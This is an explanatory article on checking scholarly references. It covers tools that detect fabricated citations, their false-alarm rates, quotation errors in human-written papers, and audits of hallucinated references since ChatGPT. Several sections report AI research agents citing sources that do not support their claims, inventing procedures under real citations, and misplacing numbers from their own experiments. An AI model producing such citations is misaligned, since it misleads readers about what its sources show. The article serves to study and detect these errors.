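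RefChecker sends doubtful references to a language model that can search the web. The model must find a page for the work itself, and the program then compares that page's details with the entry. This can confirm works that indexes omit, but not always. The documentation includes an entry for "Llama guard" by "M. A. Research", which the program flags as a likely hallucination. Llama Guard is a real safety model from Meta, and the author's name looks like "Meta AI Research" with the first two words cut to initials.

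Models also tend to flag real works they don't recognise. Without a search tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of real references in Kim and colleagues' main test, which consisted mostly of papers from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. Two newer Claude models flagged only 7% and 12% of the recent papers. Giving a model access to databases can increase these errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged about 13% of real references on its own and 43% when it could look entries up, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup failed.

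A person then has to judge the remaining references. Denny and colleagues found that most of their suspicious references were mismatched metadata, valid variants or ordinary irregularities. In İlter's audit, 326 references went to the final review and 13 were fabricated. CiteTracer has a third verdict, "potential", for cases that records cannot settle, such as nicknames ("Kate" for "Katherine") and sources like blog posts and forum threads.

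### Five tools on 104 references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) compared five freely available tools on references from three scholarly documents. They had checked all 104 references by hand and judged 33 problematic, a broad category that covered unverifiable works, wrong titles, mismatched authors or venues, faulty DOIs and inconsistent publication status.

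| Tool | Problematic references caught | Problematic references missed | Real references flagged | Real references accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 34 | 37 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 20 | 51 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 28 | 43 |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 53 | 18 |
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 36 | 35 |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference, but it wrongly flagged 51% of the real ones. HalluCiteChecker checks only titles and, as one would expect, it wrongly flagged the fewest real references (28%) but missed almost half of the problematic ones.

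HalRef did no better than chance on this set, flagging 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the real ones. The documents may be more to blame than the tool, which is designed for either a bibliography file or a PDF in the two-column style of the ACL conferences. Badalova and Mayr had practical problems including poor extraction from PDFs, incomplete databases and limits on automated queries, and they advise checking every flag by hand.

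Detectors of AI-written text, such as Pangram, are unsuitable for finding fabricated references. They estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a passage, but they don't look up the cited works to see whether they exist. A researcher can write every sentence of a paper and still include an invented reference, or have a chatbot polish the prose around an accurate list. GPTZero, best known for detecting AI-written text, offers its reference checker as a separate function.

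### CiteAudit and the trouble with general models

*CiteAudit* provides a much larger test, with 9,442 references in two sets. The first, a generated set, has 3,586 correct references and 2,500 faulty ones made by altering titles, authors or other details. The second comes from actual manuscripts and public scholarly records, and has 2,889 real references and 467 faulty ones.

The team also built its own checker from several AI components. One reads the PDF, another looks for similar references that the system has already verified, and others search the web and scholarly databases. A final component compares the results with the entry. It requires titles to match word for word but allows initials, incomplete author lists and small differences in the year. A chimeric reference might still pass, because the system accepts an entry without further search if it is similar enough to one it has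 already verified.

| System | Real references flagged, generated set | Real references flagged, manuscript set | Faulty references caught, manuscript set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 48% | 78% |
| GPTZero | 17% | 47% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14% | 14% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 26% | 75% |
| *CiteAudit*'s own checker | 4% | 5% | 95% |

GPT-5.2, a general model, flagged 1,379 of the 2,889 real references from manuscripts but none of the 3,586 in the generated set. Clean, complete records are probably much easier to recognise than the abbreviated entries people write. The team also found that general models did not reliably search when told to, and that users could not see where the evidence came from. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so the individual figures are out of date, but the difference between the two sets suggests that any test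 using tidy references may overstate how well a model works.

*CiteAudit* presents the generated set as a faithful imitation of real errors, partly because GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in both sets. That comparison leaves out GPTZero's rate of false flags on real references, which rose from 17% to 47%. The results for the team's own checker also differ between the original and revised versions of the paper. According to The Decoder's news report on the original, *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, the checker caught all 467 faulty references and flagged 100 real ones. In the revised paper, which uses a different model for the final judgment, it caught 444 faulty references and flagged 149 real ones.

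GPTZero's checker wrongly flagged a much smaller share of real references in the company's own test than in an outside one. In the company's test, Shmatko and Esau ran it on 419 real references from published papers, and it called two of them fake (0.5%). When Li and colleagues tested it on PDFs, it flagged 37% of real references. The company may have used easier references, and its test put another 6% in a "partial match" category that outside testers may have counted as flags. An editor choosing a checker should therefore try it on a few dozen references from their own field before trusting any published rate.

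### How much a flag is worth

Suppose 0.5% of the references in a body of papers are fabricated, and RefChecker performs as it did for Badalova and Mayr. Out of 10,000 references, 50 are fabricated and 9,950 are real. The program correctly flags 32 of every 33 fabricated references, or about 48, and wrongly flags 36 of every 71 real ones, or about 5,000. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, compared with 47% in the original test, where nearly a third of the references were problematic.

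The general formula, which Kim and colleagues also use, is:

share of flags that are right = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of references that are fabricated, d is the share of fabricated references that the program catches, and f is the share of real references that it flags. The next table applies the formula to results from several tests. The tests used different references and different definitions of a fault, so the table is not a ranking.

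| System and test | Correct flags per 10,000 references | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker, tested by Badalova and Mayr | 48 | about 5,000 | under 1% |
| GPTZero, tested on manuscripts by *CiteAudit* | 36 | about 4,700 | under 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tested by Kim and colleagues | 45 | about 1,500 | 3% |
| *CiteAudit*'s checker, tested on manuscripts by its makers | 48 | about 510 | 8% |
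| GPTZero, tested by Shmatko and Esau | 47 | about 47 | 50% |

The systems catch similar numbers of fabricated references, but they differ greatly in how many flags someone has to check by hand. At three minutes per flag, checking would take about 250 hours for the system in the first row and about five hours for the one in the last.

A flag is more likely to be right when there are other reasons for suspicion. About 2% of the references in the code-switching survey were fabricated, so 4% of RefChecker's flags would be right at the same error rates. In the machine learning book that Springer Nature retracted, about 70% of the flags would be right if all 25 unverifiable references were fabricated.

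RefChecker probably raises far fewer false alarms in ordinary use than it did in Badalova and Mayr's test. The 71 real references came from three documents, 39 from a single one, and all three contained bad references. Authors who leave fabricated references in their work may also be careless with their real ones. Even if we treat the 71 as a random sample, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 39% to 62%.

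The test also counted any reference that a tool marked as problematic, which is a much looser standard than counting only those marked as fabricated. RefChecker separates ordinary errors from likely hallucinations. Its sample report on "Attention Is All You Need" counts 55 errors in 68 references, and the ones it displays are trivial, such as one wrong digit in a DOI. The sample may be only illustrative, since it numbers the references out of 45 rather than 68, but it shows how readily the program reports errors in a sound reference list.

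Larger tests support the same conclusion. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that usually fewer than 1% of the references in whole conference proceedings were likely hallucinations. That could not happen if the program put half of all real references in that category. Hallucinator flagged 39% of real references in Badalova and Mayr's test but only 3% to 17% in tests by Li and colleagues. The lower figures may be too low, because Li and colleagues took their real references from the kinds of databases that such tools search.

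A false-flag rate of a few per cent seems plausible for computer science references in a clean source file. At a rate of 5%, about 9% of RefChecker's flags would be correct. The false-flag rate is probably much higher for PDFs and for lists with many reports and blog posts.

### What to do with these tools

Authors can check a reference list most easily, because they have the source file and should know which works they have read. Dismissing a false flag takes them only a minute or two, so a sensitive program such as RefChecker or CheckIfExist suits them even if half of its flags are wrong. They should run it on the BibTeX file rather than the finished PDF, and replace any doubtful entry with the publisher's record. Abbonato points out that reference managers such as Zotero and EndNote store whatever details they receive without checking them, so using one is no protection. References from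 academic search tools need only a lighter check, mainly for small errors, since Tay tested 100 of them and found almost no invented works.

Reviewers usually have a PDF, little time and a duty of confidentiality. Uploading an unpublished manuscript to an outside service may breach that duty, so Sakai and colleagues designed HalluCiteChecker to run entirely on the reviewer's own computer. A reviewer who checked only 20 of the code-switching survey's 336 references, chosen at random, would miss all seven fabricated ones about two times in three. It is better to check the references that the argument depends on, and any work that the reviewer would expect to know but doesn't. If one can't be found, the reviewer should tell the editor which searches failed, without alleging fabrication.

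Editors should use software to decide which references a person will check. Asking authors for source files prevents many extraction errors. A fast program can then clear most references and pass the rest to a slower one. Kim and colleagues tried this with their own program, which settled 882 of 1,119 entries and sent the other 237 to a language model. The combination caught 99% of faulty references and flagged about 4% of real ones. They call this result an upper bound because they developed the program alongside the test.

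Before an editor acts on any remaining flag, someone should repeat the six manual checks, and the authors should have a chance to send a copy of the cited work or a link to it. Sakai and colleagues suggest that everyone involved use the same fixed version of the databases so that authors can reproduce the result.

Readers only need to check the references they plan to rely on or repeat. They should open the work itself and take its details from there, because copying the entry also copies its errors. If they can't find the work, a few more entries from the same list are worth checking. Five entries picked at random from the retracted Springer Nature book would have included at least one unverifiable reference more than 98% of the time.

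## Checking whether a real source supports the claim

A reference can pass every check in the previous section and still not support the sentence that cites it. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that writes research papers, and it includes a small example of this problem. An audit of one of the system's papers confirmed that all nine references exist. But that paper said that MentorNet, a method for training on data with unreliable labels, selects the examples with the smallest errors, when MentorNet actually learns how much weight to give each example. It also credited a survey with a way of dividing up the field that the survey does not use.

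Citations of real sources that don't support the claim are harder to find than fabricated references because somebody has to read the cited work. Whether a reference exists is nearly a yes-or-no question, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* could test 111 million references, mostly by searching for their titles. To check support, a reader must work out what the citing sentence means, find the relevant passage in a long and perhaps paywalled document, and judge whether the two agree. Careful readers sometimes reach different judgments. An author who hasn't read the work can't judge, and about 14% of the researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed thought it acceptable to cite a paper from an AI summary without reading the original.

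### How a citation distorts its source

In the clearest cases, the source contradicts the claim. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou et al., 2026) reprints an example from biomedicine. A paper says that the mice in an earlier study did not produce a certain human protein in the gut, but according to the cited passage, they produced it most abundantly in the colon.

Overstatement is subtler, because the citing paper gets the facts roughly right but states them too strongly. One paper in the same collection justifies holding three focus groups by citing research that supposedly recommended that number. One of the cited studies had only counted how many groups other researchers held, which ranged from 1 to 96 and averaged 8.4. The same researchers later examined 205 articles that cited their work and found that about half had presented a description as a recommendation.

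A citation can also extend a finding to a population or AI model that the source didn't test. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *BibAgent*, a paper about software for catching such errors, that studies have documented misquotation rates of 10% to 25% "across disciplines", but two of the three works they cite looked only at medical journals. Citing the neuron experiments described earlier for a claim about language models in general would be the same mistake, because those experiments covered only one Alibaba model.

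Citing a secondary source sends the reader to a work that repeats the finding, such as a review article cited for how common a disease is. The claim may well be true, but the reader has to track down another document, the people who collected the data don't get the credit, and the review may have misreported their findings.

Some sources are irrelevant to the claims they are cited for. A fault in the system that resolves DOIs caused thousands of unrelated papers to cite an article about moth pheromones, and Liu and colleagues found that article cited for a sentence on organic materials in electronics. In the introduction to *FACTUM*, Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) deliberately cite Shakespeare's Sonnets for the claim that citations increase readers' trust, and they disclose this at the end.

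For anyone checking by hand, BibAgent's classification supplies a sensible order of questions:

1. Can a reader find the right work and its authors from the reference?
2. Is the work fit to serve as evidence, or is it retracted or second-hand?
3. Does it contain the claim, read in context?
4. Does the claim stay within the people, setting or task that the researchers studied?
5. Does the claim match the strength of the evidence, for instance by not turning a correlation into a cause?

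The first "no" is usually reason enough to change the sentence or the source.

### The human record before chatbots

People made these errors long before language models existed. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers "may be no more than the trappings of credibility". Medical researchers have measured these errors since the 1980s. They call them quotation errors, where a "quotation" is any claim that an author attributes to a source. In a typical study, two people independently read the cited works and rate each claim against them.

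*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 such studies, covering 32,074 quotations published between 1984 and 2022.

| Type of error | Share of quotations | Studies with data |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16.9% | 46 |
| Major error | 8.0% | 36 |
| Minor error | 7.8% | 36 |
| Secondary source | 5.3% | 18 |

The rows don't sum because each draws on a different set of studies. A major error seriously misrepresents the source. For example, one paper stated that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited works that never mention the condition. An example of a minor error is writing "42 patients" when the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

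Results vary widely around the average, and Baethge and Jergas calculate that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Some of this variation comes from the denominator. Papers cite each reference about 1.56 times on average, so counting errors per reference gives a higher rate than counting them per quotation. Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had reported a much higher rate, 25.4%, based on 28 studies. When the same two researchers recalculated the rate for those studies with a corrected denominator, it fell to 17.0%. So the drop from 25.4% to 16.9% does not mean that authors became more careful. The newer analysis found no change in 40 years and only a weak tendency for prestigious journals to do better.

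In an earlier study by Baethge, 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to the paper's message and another 74% were moderately important.

These figures are the best available baseline, since chatbots can have contributed almost nothing to them, but they come from medicine. *SemanticCite* (2025) cites an analysis that put the average at 25% in prestigious science journals. There seems to be no comparable figure for AI research. Still, the gap between the two faults is so wide that it probably exists in AI research too. If major quotation errors were only a tenth as common in surveys about language models as in medicine, they would still outnumber the fabricated references İlter found in those surveys (0.14%) by more than five to one.

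### How AI-written reports compare

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. Their software extracted each claim from the finished report along with its link, fetched the page, and asked a language model whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the claim. These are five of the results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
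|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

A reader who clicks a few links and sees that the sources are on the right subject would be reassured, often wrongly. All five models have successors, so the pattern across the columns matters more than the ranking.

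The last column probably understates how often the sources support the reports, because the judge gave no credit in uncertain cases. The software also treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, so an agent's connecting remark could count as an unsupported claim. Rao and colleagues mention two other tests with quite different results. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

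Scoring rules may explain much of this. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for research agents, instructs its automated judge to accept a reference with no quoted text if its title looks relevant. *CompareDR* (2026), which compares research reports, requires its judge to count a source that supports one part of a claim as only partial support. The same report could score well under the first rule and badly under the second.

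More searching made the agents less accurate. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained live and relevant throughout. The team thinks the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. That is plausible, but the software's rule would exaggerate the decline if longer reports also put more sentences before each link.

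Small models make these mistakes even when given a short list of documents. Dassen and colleagues gave two of Meta's Llama models up to 15 documents per report. The documents did not support 31% of the citations from the 3-billion-parameter model and 19% of those from the 8-billion-parameter one.

An error can become harder to see as it moves through a system of several agents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced one in a research system called AI-Q. An agent invented a procedure, including commands, for scheduling computing capacity on a Google cloud service. It cited Google's real documentation, which contains no such commands. A later step rewrote the passage in vaguer language and kept the citation. Readers of the final report would have found the error harder to notice, because the invented commands were the easiest part to disprove.

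Real sources can also be irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026), a paper about a system for business research, reports that a rival agent, InternAgent-1.5, produced only five fabricated references, but that about 40% of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. The comparison favours the paper's own product, so the exact share deserves some caution.

On these numbers, AI-written reports look worse than medical papers written by people. The comparison is loose because human raters judged published papers that their authors had revised, while automated judges scored raw AI output. Nobody appears to have measured whether unsupported citations in published papers have become more common since chatbots arrived. Baethge and Jergas think AI could raise or lower the rate, and suspect that their estimate may be among the last to be little affected by AI.

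### A statistic that lost its conditions

Onweller and colleagues' paper also contains a documented case of writers stating a qualified finding with more certainty as they repeat it. The finding is about how often language models invent references.

| Stage | Statement | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Naser's study | Software could not match 11.4% to 56.8% of references, depending on the model. With looser matching the range was 9.3% to 23.8%. | |
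| Onweller and colleagues' introduction | Recent studies have documented hallucination rates of 11% to 57% in commercial models. | The looser range, and the fact that "hallucinated" meant "not matched" |
| A later passage in the same paper | Rates of 11% to 57% "persist" despite advances in systems that search and cite. | The link to one test at one time |
| Constructed next step | More than half of the references that AI gives are fake. | The range, and the differences between models |

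The last row is invented to show how the series could easily continue. The link between the first two rows is inferred, but the inference is strong because both ends of the range match after rounding. The introduction cites *CiteAudit*, the benchmark for software that detects false references, instead of Naser. Either *CiteAudit* repeats the range second-hand or the citation points to the wrong paper.

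None of these steps is outrageous, but together they make a large difference. Most of Naser's near-misses turned out to be real works, so the better estimate for the worst model is about 24%, not 57%. To find this out, a reader has to notice that *CiteAudit* is an odd source for the figure, trace the figure to Naser, and read past the headline result.

### How software checks a claim

Automated checkers isolate the claim, retrieve the passage that bears on it, and judge whether the passage supports it. For the focus-group sentence, the claim is that a study recommends three groups. The relevant passage reports counts but doesn't recommend a number, so the checker should judge the claim "unsupported".

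Each step can fail. A sentence may contain two claims, and the source may address only one of them. For example, a paper may cite one study for the effect of body weight on both heart disease and cancer, when the study covers only heart disease and stroke. The retrieved paragraph may report a result without a qualification that appears ten pages later. The judge may also apply a stricter or looser standard than the reader would.

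BibAgent carries out the whole sequence:

1. It converts the paper to text and links every citation to its sentence and its reference.
2. It looks for the full text of the cited work.
3. It turns the citing sentence and each paragraph of the source into lists of numbers that are close together when the meanings are similar. It keeps the ten closest paragraphs, and a second model narrows them to three.
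4. A small model reads those paragraphs three sentences at a time and estimates the probability that they support or contradict the claim. A probability above 0.9 settles the matter.
5. If the case is still open, a large model judges it five times. BibAgent adopts the majority verdict, or returns "undecidable" if fewer than three of the five agree.

When the source is behind a paywall, BibAgent consults other papers that cite it. It groups the things those papers attribute to the source and gives each group a weight that depends on the papers' citation counts and their journals' standing. It then adds up the votes:

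V = v₁γ₁ + v₂γ₂ + … + vₖγₖ

Here γ is a group's share of the total weight, and v is +1 if the group's statement supports the claim, −1 if it contradicts it and 0 if it does neither. BibAgent accepts the citation if V is above 0.3, flags it if V is below −0.3, and otherwise abstains. It also abstains if it has fewer than six papers to consult, or if its confidence in the verdict is below 0.5. That confidence can't exceed the absolute value of V. For example, if groups with 70% of the weight support a claim and the rest contradict it, V is 0.4, so confidence is at most 0.4 and BibAgent abstains.

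Li and colleagues acknowledge that, with the paywall method, a misconception shared by many papers will look like confirmation. About half of the articles citing the focus-group study misread it in the same way. If nearly all the articles BibAgent consulted came from that half, it could approve the error.

Li and colleagues tested BibAgent on 6,350 miscitations of recent papers from 254 subject areas. A language model wrote the miscitations, and a second model and human experts checked them. With the full text available, BibAgent succeeded on 80% to 100% of them, depending on which language model it used. The same models scored 55% to 97% when they read the whole paper without BibAgent. When the full text was unavailable, BibAgent scored 54% to 80% on a subset of simpler errors, compared with 2% to 36% for models that searched the web.

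These scores are hard to translate into practice for two reasons. First, BibAgent had three attempts at each case and needed only one correct verdict with a correct explanation to succeed. A system that was right 60% of the time on independent attempts would score 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. Repeated attempts by one model are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller. The second problem is more serious. Every item in the test was a miscitation, so the results don't include a false-positive rate. At the medical error rate, if a checker caught every bad citation but wrongly flagged 20% of the good ones, about half of its flags would be wrong. That checker would still be far more useful than the fabrication checkers at the same false-alarm rate, because unsupported citations are much more common than fabricated ones.

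Liu and colleagues tested eight recent models on 1,453 citations, 504 of them correct. The models received each citing sentence together with the relevant passage. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, they scored 92% to 97% at separating correct from incorrect citations, on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The task was easier because the models didn't have to find the passage, and because nearly half of the faulty citations had no support in it at all, which was the easiest fault to recognise. When the models had to name the type of error, scores fell to between 47% and 60%, and they did poorly on overgeneralised and partly supported claims. Some of those low scores may mean only that a model noticed a problem but misclassified it.

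Several of the failures are disagreements about standards. One passage gave totals of 1,593 and 1,315 annotations, a difference of 278, and the citing sentence put the difference at 300. Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked out the exact figure and accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation, while the human annotators called it an error. Many readers would agree with the model. In another case, GPT-6.1-sol was stricter than the annotators and rejected a summary because the passage only implied one of its details. An editor who uses such a tool should decide beforehand how much rounding and inference to allow.

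Artificial test data can also make a checker look less accurate than it is. *Detecting Miscitation on the Scholarly Web through LLM-Augmented Text-Rich Graph Learning* (2026) describes a test set of computer science papers, half with planted false citations and half unchanged. If citation errors are as common in computer science as in medicine, nearly all of the unchanged papers contain real ones, and a checker could be marked wrong for finding them.

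FACTUM, by contrast, works while a language model is writing. Dassen and colleagues give the example of a model that states the correct dose of a drug, 100 mg, but cites a document that gives 10 mg. They propose that such an error leaves traces inside the model. When the model writes a citation number, FACTUM measures how closely the model's internal state matches the supplied documents, how much attention the model gives to the first token (which seems to help models combine information), how strongly its stored knowledge affects the output, and whether that knowledge and the documents push the output in the same direction. A simple classifier combines the four measures into a warning.

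The warnings are not yet reliable enough to act on. For the larger Llama model, the best version of FACTUM caught 69% of unsupported citations, but only a third of its flags were right. At those rates, it would catch about 74 of the 107 unsupported citations among the model's 572 and wrongly flag nearly 150 supported ones. Its score for ranking unsupported citations above supported ones was 0.737, where 0.5 is chance. Dassen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 37.5% over earlier methods, but that figure compares FACTUM with a method that scored 0.536. A much simpler measure, based on how low a probability the model assigned to its own text, scored 0.670.

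The signals' meaning also changed with model size. In the smaller model, stored knowledge and documents pushed in the same direction more often when a citation was correct, but in the best classifier for the larger model this relationship reversed. FACTUM would therefore need to be recalibrated for each model. It also needs access to the model's internal activity, so it can't help someone who has only the finished paper.

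A similar problem arises when the source is an AI agent's own experiment. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in 18 papers written by AI agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agents' files, but they came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A simple search of the files for each number would have approved 87% to 95% of these misplaced figures. The team's checker also compares the words around the number with the labels in the files, and 78 of the 85 claims it certified were sound. It left most claims uncertified, but people who checked those by hand could trace the majority of them. When such a checker can't confirm a claim, someone should therefore open the source before accusing the author.

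## Estimating how common fabricated references are across the sciences

Because fabricated references are rare, even a small false-alarm rate would distort a count across millions of papers. Two large audits from May 2026 handled this differently. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* measured the false-alarm rate in papers from before ChatGPT and subtracted it. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, writing in *The Lancet*, filtered out as many false alarms as it could and counted the remaining references. Both audits covered PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, but the rates they imply for it differ by a factor of about 19.

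### Subtracting the false alarms

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections: arXiv; bioRxiv, a similar server for the life sciences; SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities; and a random tenth of recent peer-reviewed papers in PubMed Central. The papers date from January 2020 to August 2025, a period that begins nearly three years before ChatGPT's release.

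Zhao, Wang and colleagues, who carried out the audit, describe how they decided whether a cited work exists in their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*:

1. They set aside references without a title, which made up 18.2% of the total.
2. For each remaining title, a search of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex returned the 20 most similar records. The software accepted a record if the two titles were within three single-character edits of each other. It also accepted one if the longer title began or ended with the whole of the shorter one, or if the insertions and deletions needed to turn one title into the other came to at most a tenth of their combined length. This step matched 95.1% of references.
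3. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed news articles, reports and other non-academic works from the remainder, which brought the unmatched rate down to 2.33%. The model then extracted the titles again from the raw entries, and a second search brought the rate down to 1.54%.
4. The software looked for the rest in Google Scholar. It accepted a work with a record of its own, a title that appeared in at least three records, or a citation-only record (one that Google Scholar builds from other papers' reference lists, with no document behind it) with at least three citations.

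These rules mostly err towards accepting references. A real title with false authors passes, and so does an invented work that enough papers have already cited. The second step would accept a real title with a few extra words at the end, much like the altered Self-Refine entry that İlter found. But if a chatbot heavily rewords a real title, the entry counts as non-existent.

Some real works still fail every step. The team therefore estimated how far the unmatched rate had risen since November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, with this regression:

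U = α + εₜ + γⱼ + error

U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched, and α is a constant. The term γⱼ gives each cited journal or conference its own normal rate of unmatched references, because some are always harder to find than others. The excess rate for month t, εₜ, is the change since November 2022 after adjusting for those differences.

Suppose 0.3% of references were unmatched in November 2022 and 0.7% in August 2025, with no change in where the cited works appeared. The excess rate would be 0.4%. About 57% of August's unmatched references (0.4 out of 0.7) would be fabricated, although the method could not identify which ones. The subtraction also removes phantom references of the kind people produced before chatbots, so the excess rate measures the increase since 2022 rather than the total.

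The method assumes that the level of false alarms has stayed the same, but it may not have, because indexes take time to add new papers. Work from the summer of 2025 that is cited in a paper from the same year has had far less time to be indexed than 2021 work cited in a 2021 paper. Some of the apparent rise could come from that delay.

A manual check makes this unlikely to explain much. Eight students searched the web, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025. In all four collections, the share they judged non-existent agreed with the share implied by the excess rate, within the margin of error. For a sample of 100, that margin is up to about ten percentage points either way, so the check supports the general size of the estimates but not their exact values. The rise also remained when the team varied the thresholds for matching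 titles and for counting Google Scholar citations.

| Collection | References extracted | Excess rate, August 2025 | Excess references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

SSRN has by far the highest rate, but it is based on the fewest references. An excess of 767 references at a rate of 1.91% implies only about 40,000 usable references that month, compared with roughly 860,000 for arXiv. SSRN offers no bulk download, so the team took the references from Crossref, which had them for 57% of the SSRN manuscripts with DOIs. SSRN has also added many papers from outside the social sciences in recent years. The rise was much the same when the team excluded those papers, so SSRN probably has the worst problem of the four, even if the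 1.91% figure is too precise.

These rates are the levels reached in August 2025, though Badalova and Mayr present them as estimates for the whole year. Because the rates were still climbing, the average for January to August would be lower.

### Where the figure of 146,932 comes from

The best-known number from the audit is its estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections in 2025. It is partly a projection, since the data stop in August. For each month, the team multiplied the excess rate by the number of references. It then fitted an exponential curve to the monthly totals:

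N = c + a × eᵇᵗ

Here N is the number of excess references in month t, and a, b and c are constants chosen to fit the observed months. The figures for the last four months of the year come from the curve.

The August totals in the table add up to 12,738. If each of the last four months was at least that high, as a rising curve implies, the projected months make up more than a third of the annual figure. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total, but the team checked only a tenth of its papers. Its count of 8,140 must be scaled up from that sample, because at a rate of 0.27% it implies about three million references a month, and the sample held about a tenth of that. "Roughly 150,000" would be a fairer way to quote the annual result than an exact six-digit figure.

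Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative because the matching rules are lenient. It also covers only four collections, which leave out almost all journals outside biomedicine.

### Which papers and authors are affected

The audit mostly supports the view that fabricated references come from many papers with one or two false entries each, rather than from a few papers with largely invented lists. In arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the corresponding rises were 1.4 and 0.02 points.

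Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence against a "few bad apples", but the SSRN data fit that conclusion less well. The share of SSRN papers with at least half of their references unmatched rose by 2 percentage points. If these additional papers have reference lists of ordinary length, their unmatched references make up at least 1% of all SSRN references, which is more than half of SSRN's 1.91% excess. A small group of very bad papers could therefore supply most of SSRN's false entries, even if most affected papers have only a few.

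To find out who writes the affected papers, the researchers paired each paper that had an unmatched reference with a paper from the same month and field that had none. They then estimated how the authors differed, allowing for the probability that an unmatched reference was a false alarm. Before 2023, last authors who cited fabricated works had published 62% fewer papers in arXiv, 63% fewer in bioRxiv, 73% fewer in SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Papers with one author or a small team also had higher rates of fabricated references than those with large teams.

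Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice an invented title, and a single author has no colleague to notice it. The same authors had largely caught up with the comparison group in output by 2025. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models helped these authors write more papers. If so, the people most likely to cite invented works are also producing a growing share of the literature. The pattern held when the team compared authors who had published the same number of papers in the citing year.

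Authors named in fabricated references were 22% less likely than those in real references to match anyone with a publication record in the field, which suggests that many of the names are invented. When a name did match a real researcher, that person had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than researchers named in comparable real references. The names were also more often male, by 6.4 percentage points.

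Researchers sometimes find out that a fabricated reference credits them. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a paper in a dental journal had cited his work. The reference's title resembled that of one of his preprints, but it named *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that didn't lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said a language model had suggested the reference, and the journal corrected it.

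The real references in affected papers also leaned more towards prominent researchers than those in papers of the same field, month and reference-list length. This probably affects who gets credit more than the lean in fabricated references does, because real references are far more numerous and indexes count them. Authors taking those references from a chatbot would explain the pattern, since Naser found that models favour highly cited work.

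### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators decide whether a submission belongs on the server, and they don't audit its references. The team obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv had rejected between January 2022 and August 2025. By the end of that period, the excess rate in rejected submissions was 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted ones. The team estimates that 78.8% of the fabricated references submitted to arXiv still appeared there.

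Moderators probably rejected most of the papers containing the other 21.2% for reasons such as a suspicious abstract or an odd format, not because they detected the false references. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the team used different software to extract the rejected papers' references. However, the programs agreed closely in a test on 2,201 papers.

For journals, the team started with 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. Journals or conferences had published 3,992 of them by December 2025, and 2,241 of those were available in PubMed Central for comparison. An estimated 85.3% of the fabricated references in these preprints were still in the published versions.

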